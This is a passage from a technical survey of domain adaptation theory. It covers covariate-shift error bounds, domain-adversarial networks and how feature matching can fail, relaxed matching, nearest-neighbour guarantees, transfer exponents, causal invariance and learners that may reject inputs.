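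Pagnoni and colleagues then prove that a learner can handle covariate shift when the source task is learnable. If H contains a rule that labels every input correctly and C is above zero, the learner can aim for a source error of Cε, which guarantees a target error of at most ε. For example, suppose that H contains a million candidate rules, one of which is right everywhere. With C = 1/2 and ε = δ = 0.1, the standard bound for finite classes shows that about 320 labelled source examples are enough, with no target data, regardless of the number of possible inputs.

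This is a fair correction to the claim that domain adaptation is hard in general, but the lower bound is still relevant. Pagnoni and colleagues compare domain adaptation with learning the source from source labels, which is hopeless here, while Ben-David and Urner compare it with learning the target from target labels, which takes one example. Ben-David and Urner's theorem is about a learner that knows something about the target, which is common enough in practice. For example, a mail provider may be sure that a simple filter would suit a new user without believing that any simple filter suits all its current users at once.

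Pagnoni and colleagues also analyse rejection sampling, which keeps each source example with a probability proportional to its estimated weight, so that the kept examples resemble target data. The method has to estimate the probability of each input separately, so the sample size in their proof grows with the number of possible inputs. The exception is when the inputs are numbers with a limited spread, because a small range then contains nearly all of them.

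Dong and colleagues' objection that worst cases may be rare applies less here than it did to the interleaved points. The error of ½ − m(n + 1)/|X| is already an average over all the ways of splitting X, so nearly every split is about as hard as the worst one. But this average treats all splits as equally likely, and almost all of them have no pattern. Dong and colleagues note that the difficulty may depend heavily on the combination of input distributions and labelling rule, and credit Ben-David and Urner with an early hint of this. If the learner knew that the presence of a single word determines the label, but not which word, it could soon identify the word from the source examples. It could then work out the common label of the unlabelled target inputs even if none of them appeared among the source examples.

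## Neural features matched across domains: zero distance and large target error

If a learner described each message only by whether it contains that one word, its source and target samples would share many inputs. Neural networks learn such descriptions from data. The numbers a network computes from an input before making a prediction are called the input's features, or representation. A representation is invariant if source and target features have the same distribution. If invariant features also predict the source labels, both the distance and the source error are small. The only term in the first error bound that can still be large is then the joint error λ, which the learner cannot measure.

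### Training features to hide the domain

The best-known method of this kind is the domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN, of Ganin and colleagues. It has three parts. A feature network turns each input into features, a label head predicts the label from them, and a domain classifier predicts whether the input came from the source or the target. In the image experiments, each training step goes as follows:

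1. The feature network computes features for 64 labelled source images and 64 unlabelled target images.
2. The label head predicts the labels of the source images, and its weights change to reduce its loss.
3. The domain classifier predicts the domain of all 128 images, and its weights change to reduce its own loss.
4. The weights of the feature network change to reduce the label loss and to *increase* the domain loss.

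The feature network therefore minimises

(label loss on the source) − α × (domain loss),

where α sets the trade-off. The fourth step needs only one addition to ordinary backpropagation, the procedure that works out from a loss how to change each weight. This is a layer between the features and the domain classifier that passes the features forward unchanged and reverses the sign of the gradient on the way back. Ganin and colleagues raise α gradually from 0 to 1, because an untrained domain classifier gives a noisy signal.

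If the domain classifier does no better than chance, the estimated distance is zero. This estimate is informative about d only if the domain classifier can pick out the regions where two label heads disagree. Ganin and colleagues require only that it be able to express everything the label head can, which fits the flawed 2006 version of the bound. In their smaller experiments, the label head and domain classifier are both linear. Two linear label heads generally disagree on a pair of opposite wedges, which no linear domain classifier can pick out. The problem is less serious in the image experiments, where the domain classifiers have extra layers.

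DANN often works. When Ganin and colleagues trained it on synthetic digits and tested it on photographs of house numbers, it closed almost 80% of the gap between training on the source alone and training on labelled target data. Another standard test is adapting from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to MNIST-M, which blends the same digits with colour photographs. According to Johansson and colleagues, earlier work on this test had reached over 55% accuracy with source data alone, over 80% when unlabelled target images were added, and over 95% with target labels. Importance weighting would have been useless because colour images have probability zero under the grey source distribution.

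On Amazon reviews the gain was much smaller. Across twelve pairs of product categories, DANN clearly lowered the estimated distance, but its average target accuracy was 76.3%, compared with 76.1% for the same network without the domain classifier. An older method achieved higher accuracy even though it increased the distance. It learns features by approximately reconstructing inputs from noisy copies, then adds these features to the original input. They raised the accuracy of a linear classifier from 76.0% to 80.2%.

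Ganin and colleagues remark that this seems to contradict the theory, but the bound allows it. A linear classifier on the extended input can express every rule it could express before, and more. A larger class has more pairs of classifiers that might disagree, so d cannot fall, and more candidates for the best shared classifier, so λ cannot rise. The experiment is what one would expect if the drop in λ mattered more. (Running DANN on the extended input raised accuracy further, to 81.3%, so lowering the distance helped there too.)

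### How matching features can raise the joint error

Johansson and colleagues use the same argument in the opposite direction. Let H be the set of all classifiers that the feature network and label head can express together. Once the features are fixed, only the label head can vary, which leaves a subset of H. Over this subset, d cannot be larger than over H, and λ cannot be smaller. Features that discard information therefore tend to reduce d, the only one of the two terms that DANN measures, while increasing λ.

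Zhao and colleagues give an example in which the whole benefit is lost this way. The source is uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½ and label 0 below. The target is uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2 and label 0 above. The classifier that outputs 1 between −½ and 3/2 is perfect in both domains, so λ is 0 if H is the class of intervals. For the same H, d is 2 because two intervals can disagree on the entire source and nowhere on the target.

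Now let the feature be z = x + 1 for source inputs and z = x − 1 for target inputs. A single function of x can do this, since the two domains lie on opposite sides of the gap between 0 and 1. Both domains are now uniform between 0 and 1, so the distance is zero for any class of label heads. But the source label is 1 when z is above ½, and the target label is 1 when z is below ½. Whatever a label head outputs at a given z, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so for every h

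S(h ≠ y) + T(h ≠ y) = 1.

| | Original inputs | Matched features |
|---|---|---|
| d/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Joint error λ | 0 | 1 |
| Lowest source error | 0 | 0 |
| Target error of a head with no source errors | depends on the interval | 1 |

The sum of d/2 and λ is 1 both before and after matching. Matching only moves the large term from the distance, which the learner could measure, to λ. Zhao and colleagues point out that a lower source error now means a higher target error, so the better DANN meets its objective, the worse it performs on the target. The covariate shift assumption holds for the inputs, because the same interval rule labels both domains, but it fails for the features.

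A different feature, the distance z from x to ½, would have worked perfectly. In both domains, z is uniform between ½ and 3/2, and the label is 1 exactly when z is below 1. This feature also gives zero distance between the domains and zero source error, so its objective value is no better than the bad feature's. Both maps can be continuous, so requiring continuity would not rule out the bad one.

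The check that Ganin and colleagues use to choose settings such as α without target labels would not detect this failure either. They train a classifier, use it to label the target inputs, train a second classifier on those labels, and test the second one on source examples whose true labels they know. In this example, the first classifier mislabels every target input. If the second classifier learns the same feature, it learns that label 1 goes with z above ½, which is correct on the source. It therefore makes no errors in the test, even though the first classifier's target error is 1.

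Johansson and colleagues show that discarding a variable can have the same effect. Their inputs lie in a square, but an example with photographs may be easier to picture. Suppose all the cats in the source are indoors and all the dogs are outdoors, while in the target it is the other way round. Each domain has equal numbers of cats and dogs. A network that keeps only the animal's shape has matched features and is right in both domains. A network that keeps only the background also has matched features, since half the pictures in each domain are indoors, but it is right on every source picture and wrong on every target picture.

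If the task were to recognise the setting rather than the animal, the source labels would be the same, but the network that keeps the shape would fail instead. By the two-labellings argument, no method can use these data to choose reliably between the features. Knowing that invariant features with a perfect classifier exist does not help, because they exist in both cases.

### A bound without λ, and the step that fails

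Zhao and colleagues also propose an upper bound in which λ does not appear. Let fₛ and fₜ be the labelling rules of the source and target. For classifiers and rules that output 0 or 1, the bound is

T(h ≠ y) ≤ S(h ≠ y) + d/2 + min{ S(fₛ ≠ fₜ), T(fₛ ≠ fₜ) }.

Under covariate shift, the two rules are the same, so the last term vanishes. Zhao and colleagues conclude that matching the input distributions and achieving a small source error is then sufficient for successful adaptation. Their conclusion is trivially true if the distributions match exactly, because the two domains are then identical, but it contradicts the impossibility theorem of Ben-David and colleagues if the distributions only nearly match, as measured by d.

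The interleaved points show that the bound is false as stated. When each domain has a thousand points and every target label is 1, the classifier that always outputs 0 makes no source errors, d/2 is 0.001, and the bound's last term is 0. The bound therefore limits the target error to 0.001, but the actual target error is 1.

The first step of the proof mistakenly replaces T(h ≠ fₜ) with S(h ≠ fₜ) + d/2. The lemma behind this step covers only disagreements between two members of H, because d compares only those regions. Here fₜ is not a threshold, and it disagrees with h on exactly the even points, a region that d does not compare. The other half of the proof makes the same replacement with fₛ.

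The bound is correct if both labelling rules belong to H, but under covariate shift λ is then 0, and the older bound already gives the same inequality. The bound can also be repaired by calculating the distance over a class that includes the labelling rules, which raises d to 2 for the interleaved points. But the learner can no longer measure this distance, because it depends on how the target is labelled.

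Zhao and colleagues argue that their bound can be tighter than the older one. Using the same two intervals and classifiers that output 0 inside an interval and 1 outside it, they compare their last term, ½, with a λ of 1. But the classifier that outputs 0 only between −1 and −½ is perfect on the source and wrong on half the target, so λ is also ½ and the example shows no advantage.

### When one label is more common in the target

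The failures so far depend on features that happen to pair up the wrong inputs. If label frequencies differ between the domains, matching the features exactly forces errors however the network pairs them. Zhao and colleagues prove this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the Kullback–Leibler divergences of two distributions from their equal mixture. In bits, it runs from 0 to 1. Its square root, J for short, obeys the triangle inequality, so going from the source labels to the target labels by way of the classifier's outputs gives

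J(source labels, target labels) ≤ J(source labels, source outputs) + J(source outputs, target outputs) + J(target outputs, target labels).

The middle term is at most J(source features, target features), because the label head computes its outputs from the features, and no computation can make two distributions easier to tell apart. Each of the other two terms is at most the square root of the error in that domain. This is because the frequency of label 1 and the frequency of output 1 differ by at most the error, and the divergence never exceeds the total variation distance. Since √a + √b is at most √(2(a + b)), it follows that

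S(h ≠ y) + T(h ≠ y) ≥ ½ (J(source labels, target labels) − J(source features, target features))²,

provided the labels differ at least as much as the features do.

A simpler argument gives a stronger result for perfectly matched features. Let pₛ and pₜ be the frequencies of label 1 in the source and target. With matched features, h outputs 1 equally often in both domains, say with probability q. The source error is then at least |q − pₛ| and the target error at least |q − pₜ|, so

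S(h ≠ y) + T(h ≠ y) ≥ |pₛ − pₜ|.

Wu, Winston and colleagues (2019) prove in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* that when the features match exactly, a classifier with no source errors has a target error of at least |pₛ − pₜ|. If the features match only approximately, this lower bound falls by at most the total variation distance between the source and target feature distributions.

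| Positives in source and target | Zhao and colleagues' lower bound | Difference in frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 0.004 | 0.1 |
| 50% and 90% | 0.07 | 0.4 |
| 10% and 90% | 0.27 | 0.8 |
| 0% and 100% | 0.5 | 1 |

With matched features, the simpler bound is always at least twice as large as the other, since J² is at most |pₛ − pₜ|. Some matched features achieve the simpler bound exactly. With 50% positives in the source and 90% in the target, the best a network can do is give two fifths of all target inputs, all of them positive, the same features as negative source inputs. The errors can still add up to more than either bound. In the example with two intervals, half the inputs in each domain have the label 1, so both bounds are 0, but the errors add up to 1.

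### What happened in experiments

Zhao and colleagues ran DANN on four transfers among MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and USPS (another set of handwritten digits). In each, target accuracy peaked within about ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. They attribute the fall to differences in how often each digit occurs.

These runs do not prove that explanation. Unadapted training is represented by a single accuracy figure rather than a curve, so ordinary overfitting to the source could account for part of the decline. A second set of runs is more convincing. Zhao and colleagues removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and adapted to the full USPS set, which made the label frequencies differ more, and the decline became steeper. The decline also became steeper in a version with only a few digits.

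Johansson and colleagues instead removed digits from the target. In one test both domains were MNIST, so the source covered the target completely and training on the source alone should have been enough. DANN's target accuracy fell steadily as more digits were removed. With MNIST-M as the target, DANN helped when few digits were missing, but as more were removed it eventually did no better than training on the source alone.

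They also kept DANN's features and trained a new label head on them with target labels. This did almost as well as training the whole network on labelled target data, so the features had kept nearly all the information needed to classify the target. The error came from the label head that DANN had learned from the source. The two intervals behave in the same way, because z determines the label exactly once we know that z comes from the target.

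Wu and colleagues tested the case in the second row of the table above, with 50% positives in the source and 90% in the target. They drew their data from normal distributions, one for each label in each domain, with a small overlap between the domains. If the features match perfectly and there are no source errors, the classifier labels half the target positive, so its accuracy must lie between 40% and 60%. DANN averaged 59.1%, close to that upper limit, while training on the source alone reached 89.4%. When both domains had 50% positives, DANN exceeded 99%.

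### Requiring coverage instead of equality

To avoid forced errors of this kind, Wu and colleagues relax the requirement that the two feature distributions be equal. They allow the target density of any feature value to be at most 1 + β times its source density, so the weight ratio C, measured on the features, is at least 1/(1 + β). With β = 0 the distributions have to be equal. If 50% of the source data and 90% of the target data are positive, avoiding errors requires a density ratio of at least 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so β must be at least 0.8.

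One way to train with this condition is to keep only a fraction 1/(1 + β) of the source examples in each batch, those the domain classifier scores as most similar to the target, and train the features to match the target on those examples. With β = 4, this is one example in five. The remaining source examples can have features that never occur in the target. On the synthetic data, this version and four others reached at least 99.5% accuracy with β = 4. With β = 0.5, which is too small, their average accuracies ranged from 46% to 99.9%.

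Wu and colleagues then used MNIST and USPS. All ten digits were equally common in the source, but in some tests the target contained only five of them. The argument about label frequencies also applies to ten labels. With only five digits in the target, perfectly matched features and no source errors, half the target images would get labels that do not occur in the target, so accuracy could not exceed 50%.

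| Source and target | Digits in target | Source data only | DANN | Relaxed matching, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS | 0–9 | 66.7% | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| MNIST to USPS | 0–4 | 74.3% | 50.0% | 81.0% |
| MNIST to USPS | 5–9 | 59.5% | 28.2% | 60.8% |
| USPS to MNIST | 0–9 | 49.4% | 81.9% | 75.6% |
| USPS to MNIST | 0–4 | 69.4% | 57.6% | 83.5% |
| USPS to MNIST | 5–9 | 30.3% | 37.1% | 41.1% |

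DANN helps in both tests with all ten digits but does worse than training on the source alone in three of the four tests with missing digits. The one result above 50% is possible because real features do not match perfectly and real classifiers make source errors. Relaxed matching beats training on the source alone in every row, though by little more than a point in one.

Choosing β still requires some idea of how much the label frequencies differ, which cannot be measured directly from unlabelled data. Setting β too high reduces accuracy. From USPS to MNIST with all ten digits, the accuracy of another version of the method fell from 75.4% at β = 1 to 58.5% at β = 4, well below that of DANN.

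Relaxed matching also does not rule out features that pair up the wrong inputs. The bad feature for the two intervals gives equal source and target distributions, so it satisfies the condition for every β. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and add an assumption about the data that excludes such cases. In the simplest version, the target consists of connected clusters, each with a single label and each overlapping the source. Their example is a source with small and medium-sized cats and dogs and a target with medium-sized and large ones.

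Suppose the feature map is continuous, it leaves a gap between the features of the two source classes, and every target feature lies where source features do. The medium-sized cats occur in the source, so their features lie on the cat side of the gap. They form a connected cluster with the large cats, and a continuous map cannot split that cluster across the gap, so the features of the large cats lie on the cat side too. A classifier with no source errors therefore classifies the whole target correctly, including the large animals that never appear in the source.

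The general theorem allows for exceptions. If the map stretches distances by at most a factor L and the gap has width Δ, it is enough that short steps, each less than Δ/L, lead from a target input to the source through inputs with the same label. The target error is then at most

(1 + β) S(h ≠ y) + 3δ₁ + 2(1 + β)δ₂ + δ₃.

Here δ₁ is the share of the target whose features violate the density condition, δ₂ the share of the source outside the two separated classes, and δ₃ the share of the target that no such path connects to the source. The learner can estimate everything except δ₃, which depends on the target labels. The result does not cover completely disjoint domains, such as the two intervals or MNIST and MNIST-M, although DANN does well on the second pair.

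### What invertible features can and cannot do

Johansson and colleagues also replace equality with coverage, and they give the cost of merging inputs a term of its own. They choose a small density ε and treat a feature value as covered if its source density is at least ε. For 0-1 loss, their bound on the target error is the sum of three terms:

- **Weighted source error.** Mistakes at covered feature values count in proportion to the ratio of target to source density, as in importance weighting. Other source mistakes have weight 1.
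- **Missing coverage.** This adds up the excess of target over source probability at feature values that are not covered and where the target density is the larger.
- **Information loss, η.** This is the extra target error that arises because the same feature value can go with different labels in the two domains.

The first two terms can be estimated without target labels, and the second can be zero even when the distributions differ. With the bad feature in the two-interval example, both terms are zero for a classifier with no source errors, but η is 1.

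Under covariate shift, η is zero if the feature map is invertible, meaning that different inputs always get different features. Each feature value then comes from a single input, whose label is the same in both domains. But an invertible map cannot usefully improve coverage, because a target input that never occurs in the source has features that never occur there either. To match disjoint domains, a network has to give source and target inputs the same features, and only the target labels can show whether it has matched the right inputs.

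Johansson and colleagues suggest keeping the features nearly invertible by also training the network to reconstruct its inputs from them. They conjecture that less invertible features generally have a larger η, but there are exceptions. In the photograph example, the network that keeps only the shape and the network that keeps only the background discard the same amount of information, yet η is 0 for one and 1 for the other.

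## Overlap plus smooth labels: a case where adaptation is guaranteed

To choose between those two networks, a learner needs an assumption about which inputs have the same label. The simplest assumption is that nearby inputs usually have the same label. Together with covariate shift and enough overlap between the domains, this gives a guarantee that requires no target data.

### Labels that rarely change between neighbours

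The earlier Lipschitz assumption on ℓ(x), the probability that x has the label 1, allows no exceptions. If every label is certain, it forces the data into clusters with empty space between them. Ben-David considers this unrealistically optimistic for natural tasks. In 2011 Urner, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David proposed a weaker condition, probabilistic Lipschitzness, which lets some inputs break the rule. An input x breaks it for a given L if there is any x′ with

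|ℓ(x) − ℓ(x′)| > L × (distance from x to x′).

For every L > 0, a random target input must break the rule with probability at most φ(L), where φ is a function fixed in advance.

Suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1, with the label 1 below ½ and 0 above it. The inputs that break the rule are those within 1/L of the boundary. If the target distribution is uniform, these inputs have probability 2/L (for L of at least 2). If the target density is proportional to the distance from the boundary, they have probability only 4/L². If no target input lies within 0.1 of the boundary, they have probability zero once L reaches 10. So φ can be small when the boundary between the labels runs through a region with few inputs.

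When the interleaved target points all have the label 1, each is at distance ξ from a source point with the opposite label, so every target point breaks the rule for every L below 1/ξ. With a thousand points per domain, φ(L) has to be 1 until L reaches about 2,000. Packing the points more densely reduces the distance d but raises this threshold. When the target labels are all 0, ℓ is constant and no input breaks the rule. A learner that can assume smooth labels can therefore rule out the first labelling, which it could not do with any amount of data alone.

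Smoothness does not help with target inputs that are far from all source data, so the guarantee also requires a weight ratio of at least C. The ratio here compares the probabilities of small boxes instead of single inputs. This condition is easier to satisfy because source and target inputs can fall in the same box without coinciding. Even the interleaved domains have nearly equal probabilities on intervals much wider than ξ, so only the smoothness assumption excludes them.

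### The nearest-neighbour guarantee

Ben-David, Shalev-Shwartz and Urner proved in 2012 that a very simple learner succeeds under these assumptions. It gives each target input the label of the nearest source example. If inputs have k features, each between 0 and 1, then the learner's target error, averaged over source samples of size m, is at most

2 opt + φ(L) + (4L√k / C) m^(−1/(k+1))

for every L > 0. Here opt is the lowest target error of any classifier whatsoever. Neither λ nor d appears. (Redko and colleagues print the exponent as −1/(k − 1) in the theorem, but their corollary and Ben-David's slides both have k + 1, which is also what the proof gives.)

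The first half of the proof bounds the distance from a target input to its nearest source example. It divides the cube of possible inputs into about s^(−k) boxes of side s. If the target input's box contains a source example, the nearest one is at most s√k away, the length of the box's diagonal. Otherwise it is at most √k away, the length of the cube's diagonal. A box with target probability p has source probability at least Cp, so it contains none of the m source examples with probability at most exp(−Cpm). The expected total target probability of the empty boxes is therefore at most the sum of p exp(−Cpm) over all boxes. Each term is at most 1/(eCm), so the sum is at most about s^(−k)/(eCm). Smaller boxes reduce the distance within a box but increase the probability that the target input's box is empty. The two effects balance when s is about m^(−1/(k+1)), and the expected distance is then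 at most a constant times (√k/C) m^(−1/(k+1)).

The second half converts distance into error. If x has the nearest neighbour x′, their labels differ with probability

ℓ(x)(1 − ℓ(x′)) + (1 − ℓ(x))ℓ(x′) ≤ 2ℓ(x)(1 − ℓ(x)) + |ℓ(x) − ℓ(x′)|.

This step uses covariate shift because the label of x′ comes from the source and the label of x comes from the target. The first term on the right is at most twice the error of the best possible classifier at x, so it contributes at most 2 opt. The second term is at most L times the distance, except for inputs that break the rule. Those inputs add at most φ(L).

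The learner's error can stay close to twice opt, however large m is. If a tenth of all labels are wrong at random, opt is 0.1, but the learner's error stays near 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 because the neighbour's label may be wrong too. A majority vote among many neighbours would reduce this error.

If all labels are certain and no input breaks the rule, opt and φ(L) are both 0. Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. The learner's target error is therefore at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ when

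m ≥ (4L√k / (Cεδ))^(k+1).

For L = 1, k = 2, C = 1/2 and ε = δ = 0.1, this is about 1.4 billion labelled source examples.

That number is far larger than the task requires. With L = 1, inputs with opposite labels are at least 1 apart in a square of side 1. If we cut the square into four boxes of side ½, each has a diagonal of about 0.71, so a target input gets the right label whenever its box contains a source example. We can ignore boxes with target probability below ε/4, because together they add at most ε to the error. Every other box has source probability at least 0.0125, so about 300 source examples are enough to put at least one in each of them with probability 90%. The general formula gives a much larger number because it counts any distance to the neighbour as possible error and because Markov's inequality is loose.

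The square-root lower bound for smooth labels also grows exponentially with the number of features, so the exponential growth with k is not just a weakness of the proof.

### Replacing source labels with unlabelled target inputs

Nearest neighbour returns a classifier outside H, which is a problem for someone who needs a half-space because it is fast or easy to interpret. Ben-David, Shalev-Shwartz and Urner solve this with a learner that labels a sample of target inputs by nearest neighbour, then trains a member of H on those labels.

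Suppose some classifier in H has zero error on the target and the nearest-neighbour labels are wrong on at most ε/3 of it. That classifier then disagrees with the nearest-neighbour labels on at most ε/3 of the target. A good learner for H finds a classifier that disagrees with them on at most 2ε/3, so its true error is at most 2ε/3 + ε/3 = ε. In the three-point example, nearest neighbour stores the three labels, and the unlabelled sample shows which two points the half-space must classify correctly.

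Ben-David and Urner give an algorithm that needs far fewer labels. Its learner knows that some classifier h* in H is perfect on the target, but not which one. It also knows a margin γ, and proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the cube into boxes of side γ/√k, so that each has a diagonal of γ.
2. Discard every source example whose box contains no target input.
3. Return the member of H with the fewest errors on the remaining source examples.

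The margin assumption is that the true labels and the outputs of h* are both constant within distance γ of any target input. A box that contains a target input lies within that distance. The labels and h* agree at the target input, so they agree throughout the box, and h* makes no errors on the source examples that remain. Every classifier in H may still do badly on the source as a whole. In the example with two halves, each classifier is wrong on half of the source, but if the boxes are small enough to separate the halves, the remaining examples all have the target's label. Without a margin, a box could contain source examples with the wrong label, as it would with interleaved points, and the third step could then choose the wrong classifier.

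The algorithm also needs overlap, in the form of a weight ratio C of at least 1/2. The relevant regions are the parts of each box on which two members of H disagree. A classifier that is wrong on much of the target is then also wrong on a good share of the remaining source examples. Writing v for the VC dimension of H and c for a constant, the number of labelled source examples needed is

m ≥ c × (v + log(1/δ)) / (Cε(1 − ε)) × log(v / (Cε(1 − ε))).

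This depends on the number of features only through v. The number of unlabelled target inputs depends on the number of boxes, b, which is about (√k/γ)^k:

n ≥ (2b/ε) ln(3b/δ).

With this many, the boxes that the target sample misses probably contain at most ε/2 of the target. (Redko and colleagues print δ as a factor inside the logarithm instead of a divisor, which would mean that a more reliable result needs less data.)

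For example, let H be the half-spaces, with γ, ε and δ all equal to 0.1. Two features give 225 boxes and require about 40,000 target inputs. Five features give about 6.4 million boxes and require about 2.5 billion target inputs, while the number of labelled source examples only about doubles. The learner needs exponentially many unlabelled inputs, but these are often much easier to get than the exponentially many labels that nearest neighbour would need. The learner still has to assume that the margin holds, because checking it would require target labels.

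### A distance that has a direction

Both guarantees require a fixed C, but a source that thins out gradually may still be useful. Kpotufe, in *Some Recent Insights on Transfer Learning*, describes a measure that allows for this, the transfer exponent, which Kpotufe and Martinet introduced in 2018. Hanneke and Kpotufe used transfer exponents in 2019 to analyse learning from a mixture of labelled source and target data. In the 2018 version, ρ ≥ 0 is a transfer exponent if there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every target input x and every radius r up to 1,

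S(ball of radius r around x) ≥ c r^ρ × T(ball of radius r around x).

With ρ = 0, this condition requires a weight ratio of at least c over balls. A larger ρ lets the source probability of small balls shrink faster than their target probability. If the source has no data near some target inputs, no finite ρ satisfies the condition.

The definition is asymmetric because transfer requires the source to cover the target but not the reverse. The distance d and total variation, however, stay the same when the domains are swapped. For threshold classifiers, the table compares d with the smallest transfer exponent.

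| Source | Target | Distance d | Transfer exponent ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Uniform from 0 to ½ | 1 | 0 |
| Uniform from 0 to ½ | Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1 | infinite |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Density 2x from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Density 2x from 0 to 1 | Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the first row, the domains are far apart by the symmetric measure, but transfer is easy because, under covariate shift, the target error of any classifier is at most twice its source error. In the second row, d is the same, but the learner never sees a label for half of the target. Kpotufe also considers domains of different dimension. If the source is uniform over a square and the target uniform over a line segment inside it, the total variation distance is 1 and the density ratio is infinite, yet ρ is only 1, the difference between the two dimensions.

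The exponent determines how much source data are worth. Suppose that |ℓ(x) − ℓ(x′)| is at most a constant times the distance to the power α, and that ℓ is within t of ½ on at most a constant times t^β of the target. The second condition limits how many target inputs have nearly random labels. Suppose also that the target is nearly uniform and that the learner has m′ labelled target examples as well as m source examples. Up to constants, the best possible excess error in the worst case is then

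(m^(D/(D + ρ/α)) + m′)^(−(β+1)/D), where D = 2 + k/α.

With two features, α = 1 and β = 0, D is 4. Ignoring constants, a million source examples are as useful as a million target labels if ρ is 0, about 63,000 if ρ is 1, and 1,000 if ρ is 4.

This rate would be the same even if the learner were given both exact input distributions, so unlabelled data can improve only the constants. The box algorithm gains much more from unlabelled data because it also assumes that H contains a perfect classifier for the target. It uses the target inputs to identify the source examples that this classifier fits.

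### When inputs have no upper limit

Transfer exponents become infinite when inputs are unbounded, according to *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Zamolodtchikov, 2026). The paper replaces them with the average of f_S(x)^(−κ) over target inputs, where f_S is the source density. This average grows when the target puts probability where the source is sparse. The threshold κ* is the value of κ above which the average is infinite.

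The task is to estimate a bounded function from noisy values, where the function is smooth of order α, with α at most 1. Both densities have to be bounded, and the probability of a small ball around x has to stay within a constant factor of the density at x times r^k. Exponential and Pareto distributions satisfy this, but normal distributions do not, because their tails fall too steeply. With m source examples and no target data, the mean squared error on the target shrinks at least as fast as

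m^(−min(κ, ω)), where ω = 2α/(2α + k),

for every κ below κ*, up to logarithmic factors. Without any shift, the usual rate for bounded inputs is m^(−ω), so the shift does not slow learning if κ* is above ω.

If both distributions are exponential, κ* is the source mean divided by the target mean. With α = 1 and a single feature, ω is 2/3, so the target mean can be almost 1.5 times the source mean without slowing the rate. If it is twice the source mean, the rate slows to about m^(−1/2). In both cases the weight ratio C is 0.

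Zamolodtchikov finds cases where the best rate from combining source data with labelled target data is faster than the best rate from either sample alone. Usually the best combined rate is only the better of the two separate rates. In the last example, a million source examples alone give an error of about 0.001, and ten thousand target examples alone give about 0.002, ignoring constants and logarithms. Together they give about 0.0005. The source sample is denser near zero and the target sample is denser in the tail, so each is more informative in a different region. The estimator averages over nearest neighbours and varies the number of neighbours by region. For Pareto distributions, lower bounds show that no estimator has a better worst-case rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

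Viel (2026), in *Nearest-neighbour matching on unbounded supports and covariate shift transfer*, estimates a single average over the target instead of a whole function. This could be the average loss of a fixed predictor, which the learner could then estimate without target labels. For each of the n target inputs, the method takes the loss at the nearest labelled source example, then averages these losses. Each source example counts once for every target input it is nearest to, so the method reweights the source without estimating a density ratio.

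The expected loss at x has to be bounded and smooth of order α, again at most 1, and the variance of the loss has to be bounded. The source probability of a small ball must be at least a constant times f_S(x) r^k, and its target probability at most a constant times f_T(x) r^k, where f_T is the target density. Finally, the integrals of f_T²/f_S and f_T/√f_S must be finite. The first is M₂, the second moment of the importance weights. The mean squared error of the estimate is then at most a constant times

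1/n + 1/m + m^(−min(1, 2α/k)).

With one or two features and α = 1, this is of order 1/n + 1/m. For more features, fitting local polynomials gives the same rate if the expected loss is smooth enough. But if overlap is so poor that the integral of f_T²/f_S^κ is finite only for some κ below 1, the worst-case error of any estimator shrinks no faster than m^(−κ), up to logarithmic factors, however smooth the expected loss is. The method suits regression better than classification, because a classifier's expected 0-1 loss usually jumps at its decision boundary.

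### What causal knowledge adds

Smoothness applies equally to all features, but a learner may know that some features are more reliable than others. A set of features is invariant if the label depends on it in the same way in both domains. In the photograph example, the animal's shape was invariant and the background was not. Source data alone cannot show which sets will be invariant for a given target, so a learner with incomplete causal knowledge has only a list of candidates. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, ask how many target labels the learner needs to choose among them.

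Their example is predicting skin cancer from its causes and symptoms. In a simplified version, the label is a number equal to the sum of two causes plus noise. Each of two symptoms equals the label plus noise, and all the noise has variance 1. In the target, both causes and the first symptom shift by an amount t, while the second symptom does not shift. With ample source data, linear regression has the following expected squared errors on the target:

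| Features used | Target error |
|---|---|
| Both causes | 1 |
| Both causes and the second symptom | 1/2 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 |

The first two sets are invariant, so their errors do not depend on t. Using all four features gives a lower error than either set when t is below about 1.22, so an invariant predictor, though safe, is not necessarily the best for a particular target.

For their general result, Kostin and colleagues assume linear regression with bounded data, covariance matrices that are not close to singular, and plenty of source data. If two candidates' target errors differ by Δ, and the better candidate is close to the best linear predictor for the target, then about 1/Δ labelled target examples are enough to do as well as the better candidate. The learner also needs at least roughly k log k target examples, however accurate the predictor must be. Learning from the target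 alone takes about k/ε examples to get within ε of the best error.

A lower bound shows that the dependence on Δ is unavoidable. Even with unlimited source data, every learner with fewer than a constant times 1/Δ target labels has an excess error of at least Δ/8 on some pair of domains, with at least a fixed positive probability. In the skin-cancer example, the gap between the last two rows of the table is 0.83 when t is 3, but about 0.007 when t is 1.2. A gap that small can require about 150 target labels, ignoring constants, although choosing the wrong candidate would then add little error.

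## Learners that may decline to answer, and measures of how hard a task is

Without target labels, a learner cannot always tell which of its candidate classifiers suits the target. In the impossibility theorems, this leads to large errors because the learner must answer on every target input. A learner that may decline to answer can guarantee a low error for any two input distributions, provided one classifier in H fits both domains.

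### Rejecting single inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, study a learner that returns a classifier h together with a set of inputs that it refuses to classify. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must satisfy

S(rejected) + T(h ≠ y and not rejected) ≤ ε.

Target inputs may all lie where the source has no data, so no learner can guarantee that it will reject few of them. The first term therefore counts rejections on the source. Limiting these still stops the learner from rejecting everything. It also keeps the rejected share of the target to at most S(rejected) + τ, where S(rejected) is the rejected share of the source and τ is the total variation distance between the source and target.

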